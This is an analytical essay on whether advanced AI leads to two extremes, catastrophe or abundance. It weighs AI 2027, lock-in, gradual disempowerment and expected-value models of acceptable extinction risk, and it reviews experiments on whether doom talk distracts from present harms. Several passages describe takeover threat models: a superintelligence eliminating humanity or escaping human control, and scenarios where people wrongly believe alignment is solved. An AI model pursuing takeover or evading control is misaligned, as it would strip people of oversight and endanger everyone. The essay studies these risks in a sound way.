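Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write "AI 2027", makes this reply with numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034. His median estimates are that AI would then take ten years to actually do half of those jobs, but only four to surpass the greatest human experts in most fields. He also doubts that adoption will stay slow. A company that installs computers needs technicians, security experts and staff training, whereas a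 sufficiently capable AI could provide all of these itself. AI companies' revenue has already grown faster than that of personal-computer companies at the same stage.

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their publications suggest. In a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the scenario's writers agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI built in the near future would not be normal. They therefore disagree mainly about whether and when such systems will appear, which a single year of rapid progress or patchy adoption cannot settle.

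The argument for two outcomes requires only that superintelligence arrive eventually. The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", has since treated the date as something governments can choose. In its *AI 2040*, a plan it recommends but does not present as a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group still thinks people can't prevent it altogether, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor's case is a strong reason to expect a long transition, but a weaker reason to think that superintelligence will never come.

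### Would one controller settle the future?

The second premise depends on lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can change once it begins. Without lock-in, a bad regime might fall after a century and a good one might decay, so no early decision would determine the long-term future.

If AI systems obeyed orders that human officials would resist, as Barak worries they would, a regime could become permanent. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that someone who controlled superintelligence could use loyal AI systems to stay in power, and would no longer have to obey the law or listen to the public or former allies. In the New York Times interview, Amodei raised a similar worry about fully autonomous drones, because constitutional protections assume that some human soldiers would disobey an illegal order.

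A single controller is less likely if several companies reach the same level at the same time. "AI 2027" gave OpenBrain a clear lead over other American companies. By the start of 2026, several American companies seemed to be competing for first place, so AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a world in which two strong rivals are only a month behind the leader. If none could defeat the others, they would have to bargain.

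Pešut expects the future to resemble the present in this respect, as "a compromise between many different stakeholders", including individual people. He gives four reasons, which he calls a quick list:

- AI will probably improve gradually, so weaker systems will already have changed the world, and on balance made it more resilient, before any system could overpower humanity.
- Its abilities will be uneven. A system might be a superhuman mathematician without being superhuman at politics or war.
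- Alignment may be fairly easy, but humanity probably won't use it to pursue the most ambitious moral goals.
- People will find it easier to trade with AI systems than pessimists suppose.

Uneven abilities and trade make a single winner less likely, and modest moral goals make a near-perfect future less likely even if people stay in control. Pešut offers little evidence for any of these four claims, and the gradual improvement he expects could still end in a takeover if the world did not become more resilient. The forecast matters for his practical advice, which would help most in a future that humans and AI systems share. He wants AI advisers that do not flatter their users, to help citizens cope with a more complicated world, and he wants people to treat AI systems well so that future ones have reason to cooperate.

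Bargaining could still lead to lock-in. In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", the American and Chinese AI systems divide up the resources of space and design a new AI whose first priority is to enforce the deal. A compromise could become as permanent as a dictatorship. If it left most people with decent but limited lives, the result would be a middle outcome that nobody could improve.

Lock-in makes the existing arrangement permanent, whether it is wonderful, terrible or mediocre. It makes outcomes cluster at the extremes only if every likely controller would be either very good or very bad for people. This is plausible for an AI that is indifferent to human life, but much less so for a committee of politicians and executives, who might sincerely care about the public and also strongly want to stay in charge.

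Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues raise a different difficulty in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes how people could lose influence without anyone seizing control. They argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after human interests. Each replacement can make sense for whoever makes it, since a company that keeps expensive human staff may lose business to one that doesn't. The changes also reinforce one another, for example when companies that have grown rich from AI use their money to influence AI law.

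People might still vote and shop during this process, but their choices would matter less and less. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in an irreversible loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe. Their argument therefore undermines the premise that a controller settles the future, but it does not show that the future will be moderate. Competition among many companies and governments could produce the bad extreme without anyone choosing it.

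The argument's weak point is its assumption that people would not stop a process they could see happening. If people lost influence slowly, they would have time to pass laws that reserve certain decisions or a share of income for humans. But they would have to pass those laws while they still had enough influence, and the laws would have to hold against competitors at home and abroad.

### Would good control bring a very good future?

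A superintelligence under good control could probably end most material shortages. The philosopher William MacAskill questions whether that would be enough in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, some of them written with Fin Moorhouse. He treats humanity's prospects as the product of two quantities, the chance of survival and the value of the future if humanity survives. Discussions of existential risk have mostly concerned survival.

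If humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and a surviving civilisation achieves 30% of the value it could have had, the expected result is 24% of the best possible (0.8 × 0.3). Raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points would increase this to 27%, while raising the quality of the surviving futures by ten points would increase it to 32%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how someone who assumes that survival guarantees a near-perfect future could overlook the larger gain.

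MacAskill thinks that few possible futures come close to the best one, because a single moral mistake could waste most of what a civilisation might have achieved. A rich, peaceful and free society might create huge numbers of digital minds that can suffer, and treat them as property. Or it might settle other solar systems and use their resources for things of little value. Losses also multiply, so a civilisation that achieved half the possible value on each of five independent factors would end up with about 3% of the total (0.5⁵).

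He does not assume that wealth or intelligence would lead everyone to the right values. Groups with different values might still do well by trading, each giving up what it cares about least. This works only if power stays divided and nobody gains by making threats.

A critic could reply that this standard is too high. If everyone alive were healthy, free and happy, most people would call the future very good, even if philosophers could describe a vastly better one. The reply is fair as applied to Musk and Altman, who promise high living standards rather than the best possible use of the universe.

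MacAskill's argument also does not put much probability on middling outcomes. On his scale, many comfortable futures would rank not far above extinction because they achieve so little of what was possible. On a scale of living standards, the same futures would rank near the top. The forecast might have two peaks on both scales, but the world of plentiful goods and mistreated digital minds would fall in the lower peak on his scale and the upper peak on the other. Anyone who claims that outcomes are bimodal therefore needs to specify which scale they are using.

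### Would the gains reach nearly everyone?

The final premise is the weakest. Workers have bargaining power because employers need them and they can refuse to work. If a machine can do a job for $2 an hour, no employer has to pay a person much more than that, and a strike costs the employer almost nothing. People must then live on what they own or are given.

Alexander thinks ownership could be broad enough to prevent a disaster. The owners of an AI economy would include the employees and shareholders of many AI companies, ordinary savers with pension funds, landowners, and the firms that supply chips, electricity and robots. They might keep the present economic and political system and share in the growth instead of fighting for sole control. Their taxes and charity could then support everyone else. He puts the chance of an AI-related underclass lasting more than a generation at only 20%,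 mainly because he expects superintelligence to follow mass unemployment fairly quickly and make it very cheap to support people.

Like Barak's argument about voters, this offers little to people without savings in countries that have no AI industry. Rich countries also might not be generous even when it would cost them little, since today they give well under 1% of their national income in foreign aid.

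"AI 2027" depends on the same assumption. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that in both endings, politicians advised by AI show an "uncharacteristic generosity" towards people who have lost their jobs. In the slowdown ending, Africa, the Middle East and South America become less important in world affairs, and then basic income and foreign aid end poverty in developing countries. Nothing in the story forces the countries with superintelligence to pay for this. Even this good ending has soaring inequality, a tiny group in control of the AI systems, and government revenue that comes almost entirely from AI companies, which the writers compare to a poor country's dependence on oil.

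Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo, ran under the line "Losing your job may be the best-case scenario". The later plan, "AI 2040", is consistent with that line. Only 8% of Americans in it have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, but the economy roughly doubles every year and a "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the gains. A reader's comment beneath the AI Futures Project announcement quotes a footnote that puts the rise in the average person's real wealth at about 200-fold over the 2030s.

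In such a world nearly everyone would be rich by today's standards, so the fourth premise would hold. But it would hold because governments had agreed to pay the dividend. If a later government cut it, the 92% without paid work could not threaten to strike. They would need some other protection, such as votes that still counted or shares the state could not take away.

### The final state and the decades before it

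Whether the world ends up at one of two extremes is a separate question from what the next few decades will be like. Suppose a troubled but stable world has a 2% chance each year of tipping permanently into either catastrophe or abundance. The chance that it has done neither is 36% after 50 years (0.98⁵⁰) and below 2% after 200. The world is almost certain to reach one of the extremes eventually, but the average wait is 50 years, longer than most people's working lives.

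If the troubled world also had a 1% chance each year of becoming permanent, perhaps under a mediocre government that no one can remove, one world in three would end up in the middle for good. This is because that lock-in would account for one of the three percentage points of change each year. The claim that the final state is bimodal therefore needs a reason why middling arrangements would be less likely to become permanent than good or terrible ones.

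Alexander, who is close to "AI 2027", gives enough estimates to show how much probability he assigns to outcomes between the extremes. He imagines a "point of no return", after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The table presents his categories as if they did not overlap.

| Outcome | Chance | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI systems past the point of no return aim to eliminate humanity | 20% | Stated |
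| Something else permanently curtails human potential | 24% | 30% of the remaining 80% |
| By 2100 the world looks like utopia to its inhabitants and would to people today | 20% | Stated |
| By 2100 it looks like utopia only to its inhabitants | 20% | 40% minus the 20% above |
| None of these | 16% | Remainder |

The remainder is rough, because his estimates for catastrophe have no deadline, while those for utopia are for 2100. A contented society that had given up important parts of human life might also belong in two rows. Still, if only a world that people today would recognise as utopia counts as abundance, even his figures leave 36% of the probability in the middle, outside both abundance and permanent disaster.

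His estimates also allow for a long transition. He gives a 50% chance that the point of no return comes within ten years of AGI, and a 25% chance that it takes more than 50 years. An agreement to pause AI could add another 20 to 50 years. Alexander puts the chance of a well-designed American–Chinese pause at 40%, yet he keeps his p(doom) at about 20%, partly because a pause mostly postpones the danger and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". An extra 30 years before a possible catastrophe could be most of a lifetime for people alive now, but a doom probability with no time limit does not count those years.

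Amodei's remark about good and bad endings is also as much about the stages leading to them as about the endings themselves. In his New York Times interview with Douthat, he said that the positive and negative worlds might be close together in their early stages, perhaps in their middle stages, and "maybe even in their fairly late stages". The published transcript has no speaker labels, but the remark is his, because it comes in the middle of his answer to Douthat's question about the poem that gave *Machines of Loving Grace* its title. The comparison that follows it in the transcript, with eating or not eating a particular fruit in a garden, appears to be Douthat's, although a list of quotations published with the transcript attributes it to Amodei.

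If Amodei meant that the endings are alike, two widely separated peaks would describe the future poorly. If he meant that the paths stay alike until a late stage, the endings could still be as far apart as Musk thinks, but people might not know which one they were heading for. His mention of early, middle and late stages fits the second reading better, though his phrase "subtle bad endings" could support the first.

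"AI 2027" shows what the second reading would mean. By 2029 both endings have cures for many diseases, an end to poverty and a generous basic income. In the race ending, most people believe that researchers have solved alignment, and they grow more confident with each week that nothing goes wrong. Health and living standards would be a poor warning sign, because they are almost the same in both worlds a year before one of them ends in extinction. People would need to know who controlled the AI systems and whether anyone could still overrule them. Paired statements usually present catastrophe and abundance as alternatives, but in the race ending people get abundance first and catastrophe afterwards.

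## Weighing a chance of catastrophe against a promise of abundance

When an AI leader pairs a chance of catastrophe with a promise of abundance, a natural way to weigh them is to calculate what economists call an expected value. This means giving each outcome a value, multiplying it by the outcome's probability, and adding the results. Under this approach, going ahead is justified if the total is positive. A farmer who plants a crop that sometimes fails is relying on the same reasoning.

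The values in this example are invented. A world about as good as one without advanced AI counts as 0, catastrophe as −100 and abundance as +100. With odds like Amodei's, a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 75% chance of abundance, the expected value is 0.25 × (−100) + 0.75 × 100 = +50, so building AI looks worthwhile.

If we keep the 25% chance of catastrophe but divide the other 75% more finely, we might have a 20% chance of a bad outcome worth −20, a 20% chance of a neutral outcome worth 0, a 20% chance of a good outcome worth +20, and a 15% chance of abundance. The total is then −25 − 4 + 0 + 4 + 15, or −10. The verdict changes with the same doom probability because 60 of the 75 percentage points go to outcomes worth much less than abundance.

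Growiec and Prettner (2025) show the same effect in *The Economics of p(doom)* by multiplying a chain of probabilities. They ask whether AI that can do all economically valuable work will arrive, whether it will take over the main decisions from people, whether its goals will then match human welfare, and whether they will stay that way. Two of their illustrative scenarios have fairly similar doom probabilities, about 20% and 15%, but the chance of full abundance is 10.5% in the first and 65% in the second. In the first scenario, the most likely result is that people stay in charge and economic growth speeds up without becoming explosive.

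The values assigned to the outcomes matter as much as their probabilities. With the original 25% chance of catastrophe and 75% chance of abundance, the expected value falls to zero if catastrophe counts as −300 instead of −100, and below zero if it counts as anything worse. Valuing catastrophe at −100 and abundance at +100 assumes that human extinction is only as bad as abundance is good, which nobody has shown.

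### Who makes this argument

Few people openly defend risking catastrophe for the benefits of AI, but the blogger Nicholas Decker does in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not stop AI development over a chance of extinction below 2%, because AI might protect humanity from other threats. Aaronson calls this kind of personal limit a "Faust parameter".

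Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases (0.98³⁵ is about 49%). He is also wary of expected values when the probabilities are tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because experts still dispute how to weigh very small chances of enormous losses, a difficulty that does not arise with odds like 25%.

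Others read Amodei as making the argument. TechRadar's summary said he believes AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but the remarks it quoted contain no such comparison. Häggström, in the 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, reads Amodei's long essay on AI's risks as a case for accelerating. Growiec and Prettner point out that company leaders who mention doom probabilities of 10–25% have kept building AI.

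Leaders who keep developing AI may not believe that the promised abundance outweighs the risk of catastrophe. Musk says he sees no way to stop AI, and Amodei fears that "the wrong people" will control it if companies in democracies go too slowly. Both are claims about what would happen if their own companies held back, which a comparison between AI and no AI leaves out.

### Choosing between routes

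Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks people should compare the current way of pursuing advanced AI with other ways of pursuing it. On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she criticizes the reasoning of those who see a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of utopia and conclude that AI is good on balance. She likens them to someone who drives to a new job at 200 mph, with a 10% chance of dying in a crash on the way and a 30% chance that the job will transform their life. The job may be well worth having, but the driver should compare driving at 200 mph with driving at a normal speed.

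Grace blames the mistake partly on talk of a single "p(doom)", which hides the differences between routes. People also talk about AI as one thing to have more or less of, although developers could build many different things. She concludes that anyone who expects a wonderful future from AI should be less willing to take a careless route, because they would lose more by dying on the way.

Suppose the example includes a second, more careful approach with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the remaining 90% divides in the same proportions as before.

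| Outcome | Value | Fast route, only two outcomes | Fast route, five outcomes | Careful route, five outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | −100 | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Bad | −20 | 0% | 20% | 24% |
| Neutral | 0 | 0% | 20% | 24% |
| Good | +20 | 0% | 20% | 24% |
| Abundance | +100 | 75% | 15% | 18% |
| Expected value | | +50 | −10 | +8 |

With five outcomes, the fast route is worse than having no advanced AI, and the careful route is better. Grace's objection also applies when the fast route has a positive total. With only two outcomes, the fast route scores +50, but a careful route with a 10% risk would score +80, so the fast route would still be the wrong choice.

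A commenter on the post replied that no available route resembles driving at a normal speed. The commenter expects that unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk, but that an attempted pause would make it more likely that a less responsible organisation builds superintelligence first. In the example, suppose an attempt at the careful route succeeds half the time and otherwise lets a reckless developer with a 40% risk take the lead. The reckless route scores −28, so the attempt averages −10, the same as carrying on. Trying would be worthwhile only if it succeeded more than half the time.

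In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists more ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less cooperative countries or into military programmes. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require dangerously strong powers of control. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI would leap forward when the pause ended. He finds it less risky for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, but says any lead is now only a few months.

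Grace accepts that the other routes might be bad or impossible, but she complains that people usually weigh the pros and cons without checking whether they are.

### How much risk growth can justify

Stanford economist Charles Jones became interested in how people like Altman both promote AI and warn about it, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for very fast economic growth. He starts from the value that economists put on staying alive. A typical estimate is $250,000 for a year of life, about six times the roughly $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year.

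Jones imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but could also wipe out humanity. The AI is worth running as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If that value is six, society should use the AI at a 1% yearly risk, where the ratio is ten, but shut it down immediately at 2%, where the ratio is five. Jones says he made up both risk levels. Nobody knows the true risk well enough to say whether it is low enough to justify running the AI.

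As people become richer, a year of life becomes more valuable, so eventually even a 1% risk is too high. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under "log utility", every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether from $40,000 to $80,000 or from $400,000 to $800,000. On that assumption, society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction during that time.

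Economists often assume that extra consumption loses value faster than this. They measure the speed with γ (gamma), which is 1 for log utility. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and in Jones's model even infinite wealth would raise an average American's wellbeing by only a sixth. As Jones remarks in slides from November 2025, nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. In the model, society should therefore stop the AI after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4%.

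In Jones's second model, humanity takes the whole risk once, at the start, and AI may lengthen lives as well as raise consumption. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2% a year. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking. The column for 3% growth uses his formula for a much smaller boom than he considers.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Growth of 3% | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
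|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 6.5% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 1.5% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 0.7% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

If growth is modest, very little risk is acceptable. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does, because years of life gained directly offset years lost, whereas extra goods bring less and less benefit. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model, from 100 to 200 years. With γ at 2, this would justify a risk of about 26% even without faster growth. On these assumptions, Amodei's promise to cure diseases could justify a substantial risk, while Musk's promise of nearly free goods could justify only a small one for people who already live comfortably.

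The model gives everyone the same consumption. Jones notes that poor people would be more willing to gamble than rich people, since extra income is worth more to the poor. But poor people would have a reason to gamble only if they shared in the growth. In a simplified case where everyone starts with the average American's consumption, γ is 2, and there is no other growth, doubling everyone's consumption would justify a one-off risk of 7.7%. If 1% of people received the entire increase, the average would still double, but the acceptable risk would fall below 0.2%. That 1% would be so close to the ceiling on wellbeing that most of their gain would add nothing to it, and the other 99% would be no better off.

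This model, like the sum in a paired statement, offers only a choice between using AI and not using it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers a third option, spending to reduce the risk. He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of economic output per head. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of national income every year to reduce AI risk was justified, even if future generations counted for nothing. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Houlden added the option of pausing to the original model and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found cases in which pausing was best.

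### Bostrom's case for a risky operation

Bostrom takes the argument about longer lives much further. Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he compares it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Everyone alive today will die of something if medicine does not improve, and about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only the interests of people who already exist.

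He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). This limit is so high because the assumed medical gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33% (1 − 40/60), not far above Jones's figures for a halved death rate. If it added two years, the limit would be about 5%.

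This figure is only a break-even point between launching now and never launching, and Bostrom's other models allow for waiting. Each year of delay means more people die before the new treatments arrive, but it also gives researchers time to make the system safer. If the risk started at 25% and safety research cut it by a fifth every year, the best wait under his simplest timing formula would be about four years, when the risk would be just under 10%. If research cut the risk by only 1% a year, it would be best to launch now, because waiting would reduce the risk so little. If research cut it by 90% a year, the best wait would be about 17 months.

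Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly to that stage and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Modest economic growth would barely change these results, because they depend mainly on health. Unequal access to treatment matters far more, and an average can hide it. If one person in ten received a 1,400-year life and everyone else kept their 40 years, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%. Launching at any risk below that would still raise the expected average, even though nine people in ten would risk death for no benefit.

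Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving their interests extra weight would make the best launch date earlier. But his paper sets aside the question of who would profit, and his argument works for these people only if the treatments superintelligence makes possible reach them. A sick person who could never get the treatment would have reason to want a later and safer launch.

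Leaving out future generations also affects the answer. In Jones's model, giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90% in one case where AI also lengthens lives. Bostrom said when he introduced the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had put off an analysis focused on humanity's long-term survival and might never do it. He later told critics of the paper that he would not endorse its person-by-person standpoint "all-things-considered". Häggström argues that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when policymakers might use it to justify a race.

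### Who bears the risk and who receives the gain

These calculations add up everybody's gains and losses as though one person were deciding for themselves. In practice, a few companies would take the risk for everyone else. Häggström gives the example of a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver does at least ask. Häggström writes that Altman has asked very few, or perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives his decisions may put at risk.

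The people who make the decision may also have more to gain. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors should be willing to take even larger risks. Jones suggests in his slides that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse, which could also explain the leaders' behaviour. His model implies that rich people should be more cautious than others if they dislike risk equally. If executives accept more danger than the public would, they may mind risk less, or they may expect profit or glory that the public will not share.

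Decker replies to the objection about consent that people endanger others every day without asking, for example by driving to work or passing on the flu, so imposing a risk of death cannot be wrong in itself. The disagreement is then about how large the risk is. This is a good answer to anyone who says that no risk is ever acceptable without consent, but Häggström accepts that some probabilities are too small to worry about. Driving is also very different from an AI company taking a 10% risk with everyone's life, because most people both impose the risk of driving and benefit from it, under laws that voters can change.

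Häggström acknowledges that the medical rule of informed consent is hard to apply to whole populations, because giving every person on Earth a veto would block any project that affected large numbers of people. In 2025 he called for democratic consent through elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed. In 2026 he asked for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" and criticised Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He suspects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, but he cites no survey to support this.

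Even if 60% of the world voted to take the gamble, the other 40% would face the same risk of death, and nobody could compensate them if it went badly. An enforceable agreement to share the medicines and the income could at least ensure that they benefited if it went well.

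## Whether the two extremes mislead the public

People can only consent to a risk they understand, and critics say that talk of catastrophe and abundance hinders public understanding of AI in three ways: it distracts people from the harms AI is already doing, makes them expect an abundance that may never come, and leaves them with no picture of a mediocre, unequal or troubled future. Evidence about one claim may have no bearing on the others. For example, a voter might read about extinction and still worry about deepfakes, yet have no idea what life would be like in a country with excellent medicine and 15% unemployment.

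### The charge of distraction

In her Intercept column *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objects to what the subheading calls the "binary between AI apocalypse and AI redemption". She wrote it in September 2026, days after Altman, Amodei and Musk joined calls for slower AI development. She found their timing suspicious because Americans of different political views were turning against things AI companies were already doing. Her examples include mass opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms.

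Lennard thinks it is a waste of time to speculate about whether the executives believe their own warnings. Either way, she argues, talk of existential risk is "highly convenient" for anyone who would rather not address known harms. She adds that the people who profit from AI will probably also profit from investment in AI safety.

Critics made similar complaints about the 2023 statement on extinction risk that many AI executives signed. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that it looked like "a media stunt" to focus everyone on science-fiction scenarios. She was more worried about polluted information and about AI systems repeating human prejudices on a large scale. Hanna and Bender's *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* later called for research and policy focused on preventing people from using the technology to hurt others.

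Some researchers who study bias and inequality complain that existential risk draws funding, students and government attention away from their work, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). Researchers concerned with existential risk dispute that this imbalance exists. Bristow and colleagues consider the division into two camps a caricature, since neither group trusts AI companies to regulate themselves and both support many of the same policies.

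### The argument in premises

Critics usually make the distraction argument in opinion pieces, which leave several steps unstated. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it lets AI companies turn public discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
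2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

If both premises are true, it follows that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether the effect would draw attention away from present harms.

| Claimed effect | Does it occur? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
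|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes; funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level | No evidence; ChatGPT probably increased both the investment and the worry | Not necessarily; money can pay for work on both kinds of harm |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly; academics and campaigners are prominent too | Probably not; executives already had money and power | Yes, if they push for self-regulation, but other industries do this as well |
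| Companies turn discussion to the future | Limited evidence | Doubtful; companies use other strategies | Somewhat, if they also play down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not, in the American examples they give | The examples suggest not | In principle |

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing prejudiced material from training data may reduce discrimination but do little to prevent a superintelligence from escaping human control, so a laboratory with a fixed budget might have to choose which problem to work on.

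The objection about causation is strong. ChatGPT's release could have led to more investment, more talk of extinction and more power for executives without any of these causing the others. Some of the evidence cited alongside it is weaker, such as a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company could silence its employees and still talk about extinction in public.

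Swoboda and colleagues also point out that interest in present harms has held steady or grown, but this does not rule out distraction. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about AI one year, 60 of them about present harms, and 300 the next year, 120 about present harms. Coverage of present harms has doubled, but its share has fallen from 60% to 40%. These totals do not show whether the other stories displaced coverage of present harms, because that depends on what the newspapers would have printed instead. Uuk, one of the co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

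### Experiments on 10,800 people

Randomised experiments can test part of the causal claim directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run online between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, and nobody took part in more than one.

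Hoes and Gilardi showed one group of participants five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

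The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their significance tests because testing many hypotheses makes chance findings more likely. "Unclear" marks results that did not pass the usual 5% threshold after this adjustment.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
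| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | Not reported | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | Not reported | −0.42 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |

The headlines increased people's worry about existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, about 7% of the scale's range. In the first study, they also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, whereas distraction would have lowered that rating.

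The only result that favours the critics comes from the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, a fall of 0.42 points. This narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). The third study, which was larger and asked participants to rate more statements, found no such fall. Its reported figures imply a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.3 points for this rating, so a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's title is a little stronger than their results. In the text, they report finding no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

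In the third study, participants in every group considered existential risks less likely than immediate harms or benefits. The online forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes called existential fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. Any bias she had would therefore probably have worked against her finding.

The main limitation is that ratings don't measure how much attention people give a risk. Someone can give both extinction and discrimination eight out of ten, then write to their representative about only one of them. Reading five headlines in one sitting also cannot reproduce the effect of weeks of alarming news. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology but not for everything that might affect opinions about AI.

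The experiments also studied individuals, whereas many critics worry about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction in a review of the research, and says the results weigh against a simple version of the distraction claim but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if readers can worry about several things at once, newspapers have limited front-page space and research funders have limited budgets.

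### How much attention the warnings received before September 2026

Warnings of AI doom can't distract many people if few notice them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that earlier warnings had mobilised the public. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after press stories about people who had killed themselves following conversations with AI systems.

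Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to dangers outside their experience. The researchers work for organisations that want to influence public debate, and they were looking for messages that would make people act, so their result does not show that people thought extinction impossible.

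The level of public concern that polls find depends on how the question is worded. When pollsters ask about losing control of AI, around 60% of people say they are concerned. But when the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People can say they are concerned about AI when asked but rarely think about it otherwise.

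By 2026 many Americans were angry about AI for more immediate reasons. The table includes several polls on data centres that Lichtenberg (2026) collected in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

| Poll | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic Foundation, five countries, June 2025 | Confident that AI will benefit humanity | 31% |
| Various polls, 2023–2025 | Concerned about loss of control of AI | About 60% |
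| Reuters/Ipsos, US, 2026 | Not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate" | 64% |
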